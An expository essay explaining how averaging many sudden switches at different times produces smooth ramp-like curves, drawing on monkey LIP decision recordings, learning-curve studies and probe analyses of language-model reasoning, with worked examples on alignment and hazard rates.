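# How averaging over responses makes sudden internal switches look like gradual build-up, in neurons and in language models

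## What is recorded, and what is averaged

Neuroscientists who study decisions and researchers who study the internals of language models often draw the same kind of graph. They record an internal signal many times and plot the average at each moment. The curve starts low and climbs smoothly until the answer. People usually take this to mean that the system decides gradually.

Activity may build up gradually in each recording, but a smoothly rising average can't establish that it does. Suppose every recording starts at a low level, jumps to a high one and stays there, with the jump at a different time in each. The mean then depends on how many recordings have jumped so far. That number grows little by little, so the mean climbs smoothly even though no single recording does.

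A *trace* is one signal over time in one recording. A *switch* is a sudden change in a trace from one lasting level to another, and a *ramp* is a gradual change over a substantial part of the trace. An *averaged curve* is the mean of many traces at each moment.

Latimer, Yates and colleagues took up this problem in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making* (2015). They studied neurons that are active while a monkey decides, and argued that most of the cells they examined switch rather than ramp. Neuroscientists have disagreed about this since. A similar question has now come up in language-model research. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues had a model steer through a small maze drawn in text. They interrupted its reasoning at many points before each move and made it choose. Averaged over 1,276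 decisions, the probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the final quarter, and they describe the preference as settling gradually rather than sharply. The preferred move also changed an average of six times per decision before it settled. This doesn't suggest one steady climb, but it doesn't show sudden switches either, because a slow drift in the probabilities can also carry one move past another.

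### The moving-dots task

Much of the neuroscience comes from a single task, which *A Role for Neural Integrators in Perceptual Decision Making* (Mazurek, Roitman and colleagues, 2003) describes in detail. A monkey fixes its gaze on a point while dots flicker inside a circular window on a screen. Some of the dots move together in one of two opposite directions, such as left or right, and the rest appear at random places. The percentage that move together is called the *coherence*. The direction is obvious at 51.2% coherence, but at 0% the monkey can only guess. The monkey answers with a rapid eye movement to one of two targets, one for each direction.

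In the reaction-time version, the monkey may answer whenever it is ready. In the fixed-duration version, the experimenters show the dots for a set time, usually one or two seconds, and often make the monkey wait before it answers. Reaction times lengthen as coherence falls, but every reaction time also includes delays from seeing and from moving the eyes, which are not part of deciding. *The Neural Basis of Decision Making* (Gold and Shadlen, 2007) reviews one data set in which these delays came to 328 milliseconds.

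Because each direction always goes with the same eye movement, experimenters can look for the decision in parts of the brain that prepare eye movements. The best studied of these is the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), in the parietal cortex. An LIP neuron fires when the monkey plans to look at a particular patch of the visual field, called the neuron's *response field*. The experimenters place one target inside this patch and keep the dots and the other target outside it, so that the neuron's firing relates to one of the two answers. They record the neuron with an electrode over many trials.

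Laboratories still use the task in more elaborate forms. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* reports recordings from 3,566 LIP neurons in two monkeys. Each monkey looked at a neutral target to signal that it had decided, then at another target to give its answer.

### Why one trial is not enough

Neurons signal with *spikes*, brief electrical pulses. The *firing rate* is the number of spikes per second to expect at a given moment. Nawrot, Aertsen and Rotter (1999), in *Single-trial estimation of neuronal firing rates*, define it as a function r(t) whose integral gives the expected count over an interval:

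expected spikes between tₐ and t_b = ∫ r(t) dt, taken from tₐ to t_b

An electrode records spikes, and the rate r(t) has to be inferred from them, which is unreliable on a single trial. A neuron firing at 30 spikes per second produces an average of 1.5 spikes in a 50-millisecond window. If spikes occur independently of one another (the Poisson assumption that modellers usually make), the window is empty on about 22% of trials and holds three or more spikes on about 19%. If the rate doubles to 60, the expected count is 3, but the window still holds at most one spike on about 20% of trials. A count of one or two is therefore weak evidence about whether the rate has doubled.

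Averaging over repeated trials reduces this error. If the true rate is 30 spikes per second, an estimate from one such window is typically off by about 25 spikes per second, while the mean of 100 trials is off by about 2.5. So experimenters line up many trials on a common event, such as the onset of the dots, and average the spike counts in each small slice of time. Nawrot and colleagues illustrate the method with 30 trials cut into slices of 30 milliseconds.

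Nawrot and colleagues warned that averaging over trials removes effects that are not locked in time to the event chosen to align the trials. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues argue in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* that, for hard decisions, this removes the interesting part of the signal, the trial-to-trial variation that might explain why the same dots lead to "left" on one trial and "right" on the next.

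An experimenter can also smooth within one trial, by replacing each spike with a small bump and adding up the bumps. This gives a rate without averaging over trials, but the rate depends heavily on the width of the bump. A wide bump can turn a sudden jump into a ramp by itself, and a narrow one leaves the noise in. In simulations by Nawrot and colleagues, a wide bump gave the best estimate of a steady rate, while a brief response lasting around 50 milliseconds needed a bump of about 20 milliseconds.

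In *Averaging is a convenient fiction of neuroscience*, published in The Transmitter, Mark Humphries also objects to averaging in principle, because other neurons in the brain can't average over trials. They can respond only to the few spikes they receive from each input at the time.

### Evidence accumulation

The averaged curves from LIP became famous because they matched a theory. Gold and Shadlen explain it with two coins in a bag, one fair and one weighted to land heads 60% of the time. One coin is drawn and tossed repeatedly, and you have to say which it is. You keep a running sum, adding log(0.6/0.5), or 0.182, for each head and log(0.4/0.5), or −0.223, for each tail. You choose the weighted coin if the sum passes an upper limit and the fair coin if it passes a lower one. If you accept a 5% chance of error either way, the limits are plus and minus log 19, about 2.94.

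With the weighted coin, the sum gains only 0.02 per toss on average, so a verdict takes about 130 tosses. But each toss moves the sum up or down by ten times that amount. Seventeen heads in a row would produce a verdict early, and an unlucky stretch of tails can produce the wrong one. *Evidence accumulation* means that noisy pieces of evidence add up in this way until the total reaches a bound. The noise explains both the mistakes and the spread of decision times.

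Mazurek and colleagues turned the idea into a model of the monkey's brain. Neurons in visual area MT respond to motion from moment to moment, and their responses correspond to the tosses. LIP neurons keep the running total, in two groups, one for each answer. The first group to reach 55 spikes per second, 15 above its starting level, determines the choice. That threshold was the only number they fitted to the monkeys' behaviour, and the model reproduced a wide range of behavioural and neural measurements.

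The averaged recordings look very much like a running total. Gold and Shadlen report that the curves for the two choices begin to separate about 220 milliseconds after the dots appear. On trials that end with a look into the response field, the rate "rises like a ramp, on average". When they group trials by reaction time, the curves reach a common level about 70 milliseconds before the eyes move. A 2012 review, *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making*, emphasizes that the slopes are steeper for stronger motion. *A conflict between spatial selection and evidence accumulation in area LIP* describes the standard interpretation, that the gradual separation of the signals is itself the decision forming, and then questions how far this holds.

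The slopes don't establish that conclusion, because the averaged curve would also steepen if stronger motion made switches come earlier or made upward switches more common. Whether the neuron accumulates or switches, a single trial would not look like the smooth averaged curve. Even a running sum of coin tosses moves up and down irregularly, and averaging many such sums leaves only the slow drift. Latimer and colleagues accept that accumulation describes choices well, but they ask the separate question of whether a neuron's firing rate follows the running total or jumps.

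### The language-model counterpart

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, the model computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, layer after layer. It uses the last layer's activations to assign a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. Many current models write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer.

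Researchers follow an answer as it forms by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property from the model's activations. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this for two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, on multiple-choice questions. They stored the activations of every layer at every token and trained probes to predict which of the four options the model would eventually choose. Probes given one token at a time did hardly better than chance, but a probe that pooled the activations of all the tokens so far worked well and gave a probability for each option at every point in the reasoning. A trace is the probability of the option finally chosen, tracked from token to token.

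Single traces from that work differ considerably. On a question about the phrase "New World Order", the probe assigned the eventual answer a probability above 90% from the start, while the model's written reasoning went through all four options three times. On a question about the programming language Python, the probability the probe assigned to one option rose to 90%. Then, in the 38th paragraph, the model wrote that the question concerned a newer version of the language, and both the written reasoning and the probe's prediction changed.

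The main results, though, are averages. Boppana and colleagues plot how often the probe's top option matches the final answer at each relative position in the reasoning, across all the questions in a set. On a set of hard science questions, this accuracy "increases gradually". But for a single response, accuracy at each position is either zero or one, so it can change only in jumps, even if the probe's probabilities change gradually.

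Language models have no spikes to count, but researchers still average over responses, mostly because a single response is weak evidence about the model. Questions differ, the same question can produce different reasoning each time, and probes make errors. Responses also differ in length, so researchers often rescale them to a common span of 0 to 100% before taking the mean. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), for example, plots the accuracy of the answers that models are made to give at each tenth of their reasoning.

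Averaging responses can hide a pattern even within a single model. *AbductionBench* (2026) tests reasoning from clues to an explanation. Two of the models it covers settle on their answers once, in the last fifth of the reasoning. A third, from the GPT family, seems to commit at one of two very different points, depending on the response. Averaging its responses would show partial commitment at both points, even if no single response was ever partly committed.

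### How far the comparison goes

The two kinds of experiment line up roughly as follows.

| Monkey | Language model |
|---|---|
| one trial | one response |
| firing rate, inferred from spikes | probe score, computed from activations |
| time since the dots appeared | token position, or share of the reasoning completed |
| reaction time | length of the response |
| coherence of the motion | difficulty of the question |

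Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026), in *Counting on Thinking*, gave language models almost the same task as the monkey's. Each model saw a series of letters, one per turn of a conversation, and was asked which of two target letters had come up more often. In the standard condition, the series had 40 letters and a coherence of 0.10, meaning 22 of one letter and 18 of the other. Keeping a running difference between the two counts solves the task perfectly.

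Their results also show where the table is weakest. A monkey takes longer when the motion is weaker, but the models' reasoning grew mainly with the number of letters and depended less on how close the count was, because the models went back and recounted. Response length therefore reflects how much work there is to write out at least as much as how difficult the choice is. It is also an unreliable measure of when the model made its choice. In the maze experiment of Okcu and colleagues, the preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, but the model kept writing. That is closer to the fixed-duration version of the dots task, in which a monkey has probably often decided well before the dots disappear.

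Language models have no counterpart to spike noise. Feeding the same text into the same model again produces the same activations, apart from small rounding differences, so the activations in a single response can be read without averaging over many. For neurons, spike noise made averaging close to a necessity. Reading single traces from a model still takes care, because probes, forced answers and repeated sampling can each make a change appear earlier or later than it happened.

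A researcher can also stop a language model's response at any token and generate many continuations from that point to see how many end in the same answer. This isn't possible with a monkey, because a trial can't be restarted partway through. Generating the continuations takes a lot of compute for very large models and long reasoning, which is one reason Boppana and colleagues prefer probes.

The most basic difference is where chance enters. In the models that Latimer and colleagues fitted to neurons, the hidden firing rate varies randomly from trial to trial, and the spikes then vary randomly around that rate. In a language model, chance enters when tokens are sampled, and each sampled token becomes input for everything that follows. When Okcu and colleagues moved reasoning text from one decision into another, the model's forced choices followed the transplanted text. *On Language Drift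 during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar swap, in which reasoning of about the same length from a different question lowered the probability of the original answer, on average, in every model tested. In examples that Xue and colleagues examined closely, the model used the counts it had written down to produce its answer.

A chance word can change the course of a response, and from then on the activations partly reflect the text already written. *Why2Speak* (2026) warns that activations taken after the reasoning may hold information copied from the model's own explanation. In its experiments, a probe for the model's decision scored between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning and 0.976 at the end, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such a late rise could reflect a decision forming, or the probe detecting a conclusion the model has just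 written.

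## How an average of sudden switches becomes a ramp

Suppose again that each trace jumps once, from a low level a to a high level b. Its *switch time*, T, is the moment, token or sentence at which it jumps, and T varies from trace to trace. At any time t, the traces that have already jumped each contribute b to the mean, and the rest contribute a. If F(t) is the share that has jumped by time t, then

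averaged curve at t = a × (1 − F(t)) + b × F(t) = a + (b − a) × F(t)

F is the *cumulative distribution* of T. It starts at 0, never falls, and reaches 1 once every trace has switched. The averaged curve is this distribution scaled to run from a to b. Its slope is (b − a) × f(t), where f(t) is the share of traces that switch per unit of time around t. The formula doesn't include the speed at which a single trace changes. The curve is steep when many traces switch at about the same time and shallow when few do.

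With a finite number of traces, F is a staircase with one step per trace, but the steps soon become too small to see as the number of traces grows. In the maze experiment of Okcu and colleagues, which had 1,276 decisions, a single decision jumping from 0 to 1 would move the mean by less than 0.001. In the work of Boppana and colleagues, the accuracy curve would be F itself if the probe's top option changed to the final answer exactly once in every response.

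### Ten responses of forty sentences

Suppose a model writes ten responses of 40 sentences each, and a probe gives a score after every sentence. In every response the score starts at 0.1 and jumps to 0.9 in a single sentence. The jump comes at sentence 4 in one response, sentence 8 in another, and so on up to sentence 40. Each jump raises one of the ten scores by 0.8, so the mean climbs by 0.08 every four sentences. The table compares this mean with a true ramp that starts at 0.1 and gains 0.02 per sentence.

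| Sentence | Responses already at 0.9 | Mean of the ten | True ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 23 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 28 | 7 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The mean never differs from the ramp by more than 0.06, even though no response ever scores between 0.1 and 0.9. With forty responses, one switching at each sentence, the mean and the ramp would be equal at every sentence.

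If the same ten responses instead switch close together, two at each of sentences 18 to 22, the mean climbs by 0.16 per sentence, eight times as fast as before, even though each response jumps by the same amount.

If we know from other evidence that the traces switch, we can turn the formula around:

share already switched = (mean − a) / (b − a)

If each response switches suddenly, a mean of 0.50 at sentence 20 means that half the responses have switched, and the curve crosses the halfway level at the median switch time. If the responses ramp up gradually instead, the same mean indicates that every response is halfway up. The mean is enough for someone who plans to cut the reasoning off at sentence 20 and wants to know how often the answer will already be the final one, provided the scores are accurate probabilities. But someone looking for the moment of change in a particular response needs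 to know whether it switches or ramps, because a ramp has no such moment.

Real traces differ in their low and high levels. If the size of a trace's jump doesn't depend on its timing, the formula still holds with the average low and high levels in place of a and b. But if traces that switch early also make larger jumps, those jumps make the averaged curve rise faster at the start, and the formula overestimates the share of traces that have already switched.

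### When each transition takes time

Few real transitions are instantaneous. Suppose that every trace climbs from a to b along the same S-shaped path, centred on its own switch time. Let G(x) be the fraction of the climb that a trace has completed x sentences after its centre, with negative x for the sentences before it. The mean is then

averaged curve at t = a + (b − a) × ∫ G(t − u) f(u) du

The integral is a *convolution*. It places a copy of the S-shaped path at every possible switch time u, weights each copy by how common that switch time is, and adds the copies up.

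There is a shortcut for working out how wide the result is. G runs from 0 to 1, as a cumulative distribution does, so we can treat it as the cumulative distribution of an imaginary random delay W. The integral is then the probability that T + W is no greater than t. When two quantities are independent, the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. So if σ is the standard deviation of the switch times and s is the standard deviation of W,

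standard deviation of the averaged curve = √(σ² + s²)

Here s measures how long a single transition takes. If the path has the shape of a cumulative normal distribution, about 68% of the climb happens within one s of the centre, and the climb from 10% to 90% takes 2.56 × s. The formula assumes that late transitions take as long as early ones.

If switch times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 12 sentences and every switch is instantaneous, the mean takes 2.56 × 12, or about 31, sentences to rise from 10% to 90%. If each transition is instead gradual, with a standard deviation s of 5 sentences, a single response takes about 13 sentences to make that rise. The combined standard deviation is √(144 + 25) = 13, so the mean takes about 33 sentences, only two or three more than with instantaneous switches. The squares of the two standard deviations add, so the larger one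 mostly determines the width of the averaged curve.

We can't tell from the mean curve alone whether individual responses switch suddenly or gradually, however many responses we average. Instantaneous switches whose times have a standard deviation σ of 13 sentences give exactly the same curve as gradual transitions with an s of 5 and a σ of 12. So do identical ramps with an s of 13, all centred on the same sentence. The curve is the same whenever σ² + s² equals 169. Even if we knew that σ was 12, we would need a lot of data to distinguish instantaneous switches from transitions with an s of 5. With 100 instantaneous switches, the estimate of the standard deviation is typically off by about 0.85 sentences, nearly as much as the one-sentence difference we are looking for.

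A steep averaged curve does limit how gradual the individual transitions can be, because s can't exceed the standard deviation of the whole curve. If no trace ever falls, and the mean is flat except between sentences 18 and 22, then no trace moved outside those sentences. A sharp average is therefore good evidence that the individual changes are fast and close together in time. When the average is gradual, the cause could be slow changes, fast changes at scattered times, or a mix of the two. Researchers can still separate σ from s with other statistics, such as the variance across traces, or by examining individual traces.

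Smoothing is also a convolution, and it can make a jump in a single trace look gradual. A moving average over w sentences adds w²/12 to the variance, which has little effect on an averaged curve whose ramp is already wide.

### A medical example

Burger, van der Merwe and Lesaffre (2026), in *Population-average trajectories and slopes in smooth random changepoint mixed models*, derive the same sum of variances for medical records. Their example uses 361 measurements of HIV in the blood of 46 people starting treatment. The amount of virus usually falls very quickly at first and then levels off. When they fitted two straight lines to each patient's record, the median early slope was a fall of 3.99 per month on a log₁₀ scale, or nearly ten-thousandfold, and the median late slope was close to zero. The rate of decline may change suddenly here, but the level never jumps, so the rate is the quantity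 to examine for a sudden switch.

In their model, each patient's rate of decline moves from its early value to its late one along a cumulative normal curve with its own centre and sharpness κ, where 1/κ corresponds to s. For a given sharpness, and ignoring the limits they place on when a bend can occur, the average rate also follows a cumulative normal curve, with standard deviation √(σ² + 1/κ²). The average stays smooth even if every patient's decline bends abruptly, because the bends come at different times. Burger and colleagues point out that a smooth population curve therefore doesn't imply smooth changes in individual patients.

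They then fitted an abrupt version and a gradual version to the patients' own measurements. The gradual version predicted measurements left out of the fit better, by 21.1 units of log predictive score (standard error 7.0). At the most common sharpness in that fit, one patient's bend takes roughly 0.7 months to go from 10% to 90%, whereas the spread in timing alone would account for only about 0.24 months. So most of the smoothness in this average seems to come from gradual change within each patient, which only individual records could show. The evidence is still rather thin, because the patients gave a median of eight measurements each, and Burger and colleagues caution that the timing and the width of a change are hard to separate in sparse data.

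The same work shows that the curve for a "typical patient" can also mislead. Medical reports often draw this curve by putting average parameter values into the formula for one patient. With variation like that in the HIV data, the typical curve differs from the true average by as much as 0.412 on the log scale, a factor of 2.6 in the amount of virus. The typical curve flattens while the average is still falling, because some patients are still in their steep phase.

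### Traces that never switch, or switch the other way

So far every trace has switched once, upward, during the recording. Language-model responses are less orderly. On the "New World Order" question described earlier, the probe favoured the eventual answer from the start. Other responses may end without settling at all. Let q be the share of traces that start high and n the share that stay low throughout. Then

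averaged curve at t = a + (b − a) × [q + (1 − q − n) × F(t)]

where F now describes only the traces that switch during the recording. Suppose that two of the ten responses start at 0.9, three stay at 0.1, and five switch at sentences 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40. The mean starts at 0.26 and ends at 0.66. It would be easy to take this for a model that begins with a slight leaning and ends up moderately confident, which isn't true of any of the ten responses.

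Switches in opposite directions can produce the same final value. If ten responses start at 0.5, and seven jump up to 0.9 while three drop to 0.1, the mean again ends at 0.66. If five jump up and five drop, with the same timing, the mean stays at 0.5 throughout, even though every trace has switched.

The slope of the average also depends on the direction of the switches, which matters for the monkey experiments. Suppose a neuron's firing rate jumps up on some trials and down by the same amount on the others. The mean rises by 0.2 of a jump if 60% of the jumps go up, and by 0.8 of a jump if 90% do. The averaged curve is four times as steep in the second case, even though the switches happen no earlier and no faster. Experimenters can reduce this problem by sorting trials by the monkey's final choice, at least if the direction of the switch determines that choice. In language models, tracking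 the probability of the model's final choice has a similar effect. It also makes the curve very likely to end high, because researchers select that option after seeing what the model chose.

Some traces rise and fall several times, so their average at time t measures the share that are high at that moment rather than the share that have switched for good. In the maze experiment, the preferred move changed repeatedly, so a mean halfway up could include many decisions in which the trace had already risen and fallen back.

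### The hazard rate

The slope of the averaged curve depends on how many traces switch at a given moment out of all the traces. Often we would rather know how likely a trace is to switch now if it hasn't switched yet. This is the *hazard rate*:

h(t) = f(t) / (1 − F(t))

Death rates are a familiar example. Far more people die at 85 than at 100 because few live to 100, but a 100-year-old is more likely than an 85-year-old to die within the year.

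In the original ten-response example, one of the ten responses switches at sentence 4, so the hazard there, meaning the chance that a response that hasn't yet switched does so at that sentence, is 0.10. At sentence 20 one of the remaining six switches, for a hazard of about 0.17, and at sentence 36 one of the remaining two switches, for a hazard of 0.50. The averaged curve climbs at a steady pace even though the hazard keeps growing.

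A constant hazard gives a very different curve. Suppose each response still at 0.1 has a 5% chance of jumping to 0.9 at every sentence. About half will have switched by sentence 14. The mean gains 0.04 at the first sentence but only about 0.01 at sentence 28, when three-quarters of the responses have already switched. The remaining responses are as likely to switch as they ever were, but someone who saw only the mean might think the process was slowing down.

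Calculating a hazard from pooled responses brings back the problem of averaging. If half the questions are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.20, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 0.02, the pooled hazard starts at 0.11. After 20 sentences it has dropped to about 0.023, even though the hazard hasn't fallen for any single response, because almost all the responses to easy questions have switched by then. Traces that never switch also make the pooled hazard fall over time, since their hazard is zero throughout.

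The hazard rate also helps explain how sudden switches and gradual build-up can occur together. If evidence accumulates somewhere the researcher isn't measuring, and the measured trace jumps when the total reaches a bound, the trace switches suddenly while the hazard changes gradually. Finding sudden switches in one signal therefore doesn't rule out a gradual process behind it.

### Averaged learning curves

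Psychologists knew about this problem long before neuroscientists began to argue about LIP. *Slow or sudden* (Moore and Kuchibhotla, 2022) traces it to the 1930s, when Krechevsky argued that valid information about behaviour comes only from studying individual animals. The best-known warning came from the psychologist William Estes in 1956. According to *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* (Smith and Ell, 2015), Estes saw that infinitely many sets of individual curves can produce the same mean, so averaged data generally can't establish the shape of any individual's learning curve.

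Smith and Ell illustrate the point with 50 simulated learners who sort items into categories over 100 blocks of six trials. Each learner guesses, getting about 50% right, until a sudden insight raises accuracy to nearly 100%. The timing of the insights follows a normal distribution with a mean of 50 blocks and a standard deviation of 32. Average accuracy should therefore be about 55% at block 10, 75% at block 50 and 95% at block 90, and the simulated average does look gradual. About 6% of insights would fall before the first block and another 6% after the last, so a few learners would be accurate from the start or never improve. Smith and Ell note that a researcher could fit a standard model of gradual learning to this average, even though the model would describe none of the learners.

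Musfeld and Oberauer (2026), in *Revisiting Hebb*, simulated people who learn gradually at different rates and people who learn everything in a single repetition at different times. The average learning curves of the two groups were almost identical. They then examined two real experiments in which people recalled many sets of items, one of which was repeated. About 300 people recalled sequences of nine consonants in one experiment, and about 300 recalled arrays of six coloured squares in the other. On average, recall of the repeated set improved gradually in both experiments.

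Musfeld and Oberauer fitted a model that gave each person their own starting point and speed of learning, and allowed for some people never learning. The estimated curves began with a delay and then rose much more steeply than the averages. The two experiments differed mainly in how many people learned and when they started (n and F in the terms used above), while people who had begun to learn did so at similar speeds. Comparing the averaged curves would therefore have been a poor way to compare speeds of learning.

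Individual records don't always show sudden changes, however. Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, trained rats to expect food during a light or a sound, and counted how often they put their heads into the food tray during the signal. A common theory holds that each trial closes a fixed fraction of the gap between what the animal has learned and the most it can learn, so the learning curve is steepest at the start and levels off exponentially. Sudden switches with a constant hazard give the same curve when averaged over animals, because a fixed fraction of the animals that haven't yet switched do so on each trial. The average over Harris's rats matched an exponential almost perfectly, which supports both accounts equally.

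Harris fitted each of 22 rats' responses over 360 trials with a curve flexible enough to match either a step or a slow climb. On average, responding took 129 trials to go from 10% to 90% of its final level, with a range of 7 to 357. Most of these rats evidently didn't switch in a single trial. But the curve allows only one rise, so a rat that improved in several jumps could also have looked gradual.

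How gradual learning looks also depends on what the experimenter measures. Moore and Kuchibhotla describe mice that learned to lick for water after one tone and to hold back after another. On ordinary trials, the mice improved slowly and at different rates. When the experimenters withheld the water on a few trials, the same mice told the tones apart much earlier in training, and their improvement on those trials was rapid and similar across mice. Moore and Kuchibhotla argue that the mice learn the rule quickly but take longer to act on it when water is available.

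## Lining responses up on an event instead of the start

The width of an averaged curve depends partly on which point in each trace is treated as time zero. So far, that point has been the first sentence of the response or the onset of the dots. A researcher can also count backwards from the end, count from some event in between, or measure position as a percentage of the whole trace. This choice is called the *alignment*.

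Suppose time zero is an event that happens at time E in each trace. The averaged curve then depends on the spread of T − E, the distance from the event to the switch:

variance of (T − E) = σ² + σ_E² − 2ρσσ_E

As before, σ is the standard deviation of the switch times, while σ_E is the standard deviation of the event times and ρ is the correlation between the two. If σ and σ_E are both 12 sentences and ρ is 0.9, aligning on the event cuts the spread from 12 sentences to about 5. If ρ is only 0.3, the spread grows to about 14, so the event is a worse reference point than the start.

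Moving time zero doesn't change s, the time each transition takes. If aligning the traces on an independent event makes the average curve much steeper, much of its original width came from the transitions happening at different times. If the curve stays gradual, the transitions themselves may be gradual, or their timing may have little relation to the event.

### Start, end and share of length

The table shows where three responses, of 20, 50 and 100 sentences, would switch under three different timing rules.

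| When each response switches | Sentences from the start | Share of the length | Sentences before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| At sentence 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 50%, 20%, 10% | 10, 40, 90 |
| Halfway through | 10, 25, 50 | 50%, 50%, 50% | 10, 25, 50 |
| Ten sentences before the end | 10, 40, 90 | 50%, 80%, 90% | 10, 10, 10 |

Each alignment gives a sharp average under one rule and a gradual one under the other two. If all three responses jump from 0.1 to 0.9 at sentence 10, the average aligned to the start makes the same jump. If they are aligned by percentage of length instead, the mean rises to 0.37 at 10%, 0.63 at 20% and 0.90 at 50%.

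Rescaling time suits a model that goes through the same stages at different speeds. It also changes how long a transition appears to take, because five sentences are a quarter of the shortest response here but a twentieth of the longest. In *Time-warping analysis for biological signals*, Krotov, Sharif Razavian and colleagues (2025) generated 500 artificial signals with two main peaks that varied in height, width and timing. Averaging made the peaks too low and too wide, whether the signals were lined up at the start or rescaled in time.

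In the maze experiment, measuring position from the start or as a share of the reasoning's length doesn't line the decisions up well, because the model commits at different points on both measures. Okcu and colleagues define commitment as the earliest point after which the model's preferred move stays the same. The median commitment came 32% of the way through the reasoning in the shortest quarter of decisions and 60% of the way through in the longest quarter. The shortest quarter ran to at most 642 tokens and the longest to at least 2,605. So the model had committed within about 205 tokens in half of the short decisions, but still hadn't committed by about token 1,560 in half of the long ones. Their averaged curve uses rescaled positions, which don't remove these differences in timing, so some of its slope must come from them.

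### When the set of responses changes

Counting from the start causes another problem, because short responses drop out of the average as they end. Half of the decisions in the maze experiment had finished by token 1,480, and only a quarter went past token 2,605. The mean at token 3,000 describes only the long decisions, which probably differ from the rest in difficulty as well as length.

When responses have different lengths, averaging over those that haven't ended can produce a trend even if no individual trace changes. Suppose that 100 responses have lengths of 1 to 100 sentences, one of each length, and that each has a constant score equal to its length divided by 100. The mean score of the remaining responses rises in a straight line, from about 0.5 at the first sentence to 0.75 at sentence 50 and 1.0 at sentence 100. A probe for the difficulty of the question might behave a little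 like this, since hard questions tend to get long responses.

*Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (2026) gives a formula for this kind of average. The readout comes from the activations of a model that tracks moving objects, and is aligned on the moment two objects touch or one disappears behind another. At each distance from that moment, the average includes only the sequences that extend that far. Sequences therefore drop out on both sides of an event in the middle, but only toward the beginning when the average is aligned on the end. Krotov and colleagues saw the second effect in recordings of people trying to hit a target with a whip. Averages of hand speed aligned on the end of the throw kept the shape of individual throws better than averages aligned on the start, but their early parts were unreliable because fewer throws reached back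 that far.

The set of decisions being averaged also changes in one of the maze experiment's checks. To rule out that the model was only repeating a move it had already named, Okcu and colleagues recalculated the curve using only points before the first mention of a candidate move. The probability of the eventual move still rose from 0.35 to 0.92. But half of the decisions had reached their first mention by 30% of the reasoning, so they had dropped out of the average by then. The late part of the curve comes from the smaller group of decisions in which the model took unusually long to name a move, so we can't infer that a typical decision went from 0.35 to 0.92 before the first mention.

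The simplest remedy is to average the same responses at every position, for example by plotting the first 50 sentences of only those responses that have at least 50. Another is to group responses by length and average each group separately. Rescaling also avoids the problem, because every response has a halfway point, but it introduces the distortions described above.

### Events outside the signal

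An event within the recording is often a better reference point than its start or end. Williams, Poole and colleagues (2020) give an example from smell in *Discovering Precise Temporal Patterns in Large-Scale Neural Recordings*. When experimenters align a mouse's neural responses on the release of an odour, their timing looks imprecise because the delay before the mouse breathes in varies. The same responses are far more consistent when aligned on the start of the breath. According to earlier work they cite, aligning on the wrong event can make spike timing look two to four times less precise than it is.

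There may be no single right event to align on. In another of their data sets, rats had to press a lever twice, about 780 milliseconds apart, but the gap mostly varied between 521 and 976 milliseconds. Some neurons responded to the first press and others to the second, so aligning trials on either press blurred part of the recording. Many neurons also fired in a rhythm of six to seven cycles per second that wasn't locked to either press. This rhythm appeared only when Williams and colleagues used the spikes to estimate a separate time shift for each trial.

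In a language model, the event might be the arrival of a search result, the first mention of an option or the first token of the answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, counted back from the first token at which a program could read off the answer, and found that the model's preference had settled 17 to 31 tokens earlier on average. Their prompts set a fixed layout with the answer on the last line, so the preference had little influence on when the answer came.

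The event used for alignment should be independent of the signal. If the signal triggers the event, aligning on the event selects moments when the signal happened to be high. *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012) made this argument about the *readiness potential*, a slow change in scalp voltage that begins a second or more before people move of their own accord. This potential appears in averages aligned on the movement, and many researchers took it as a sign that the brain was preparing to move.

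Schurger and colleagues simulated a signal that fluctuates at random near a threshold and triggers a movement when it crosses. Just before a crossing, the signal must have been heading towards the threshold, so the average aligned on the crossing rises gradually even though no distinct process started a second earlier. They chose the model's settings to match how long people waited before pressing a button. With the same settings, the model also reproduced the shape of the readiness potential up to 0.15 seconds before the movement (r² = 0.96).

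They then tested their account in a second experiment, where people had to press as soon as they heard a click that came at an unpredictable time. If the voltage fluctuates all the time, people should react fastest when it already happens to be near the threshold. Before the click, the voltage was closer to the threshold on the fastest third of trials than on the slowest third, although nobody could have been preparing for that particular click. The result supports their account, but *Probing for intentions* describes the meaning of the readiness potential as still contested.

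The size of this effect is easy to estimate for a random walk, in which each change is independent and equally likely to go up or down. If the walk starts far below a threshold, its average distance below the threshold is about 16 times the standard deviation of a single change 100 sentences before it first crosses, and about 8 times 25 sentences before. The average climbs towards the crossing even though the walk has no tendency to rise. A researcher who aligns responses on the first sentence where a probe's score passes 0.9 could see the same kind of climb.

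### Aligning on a switch found in the data

If the traces switch, the ideal time zero is the switch itself, because T − E is then zero in every trace and the average shows the shape of a single transition. But no outside event marks the switch, so the researcher has to find it in the same noisy trace. Latimer and colleagues did this with LIP neurons. The averages ramp when aligned on the dots and jump when aligned on the inferred switches, but they caution that the realigned averages alone don't rule out ramping.

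But this procedure produces a jump even when there is no switch. In a random walk with 50 changes, all drawn from the same normal distribution with a mean of zero, the largest rise averages about 2.25 standard deviations. If we line up many such walks on their largest rises, their average jumps by about 2.25 standard deviations at time zero.

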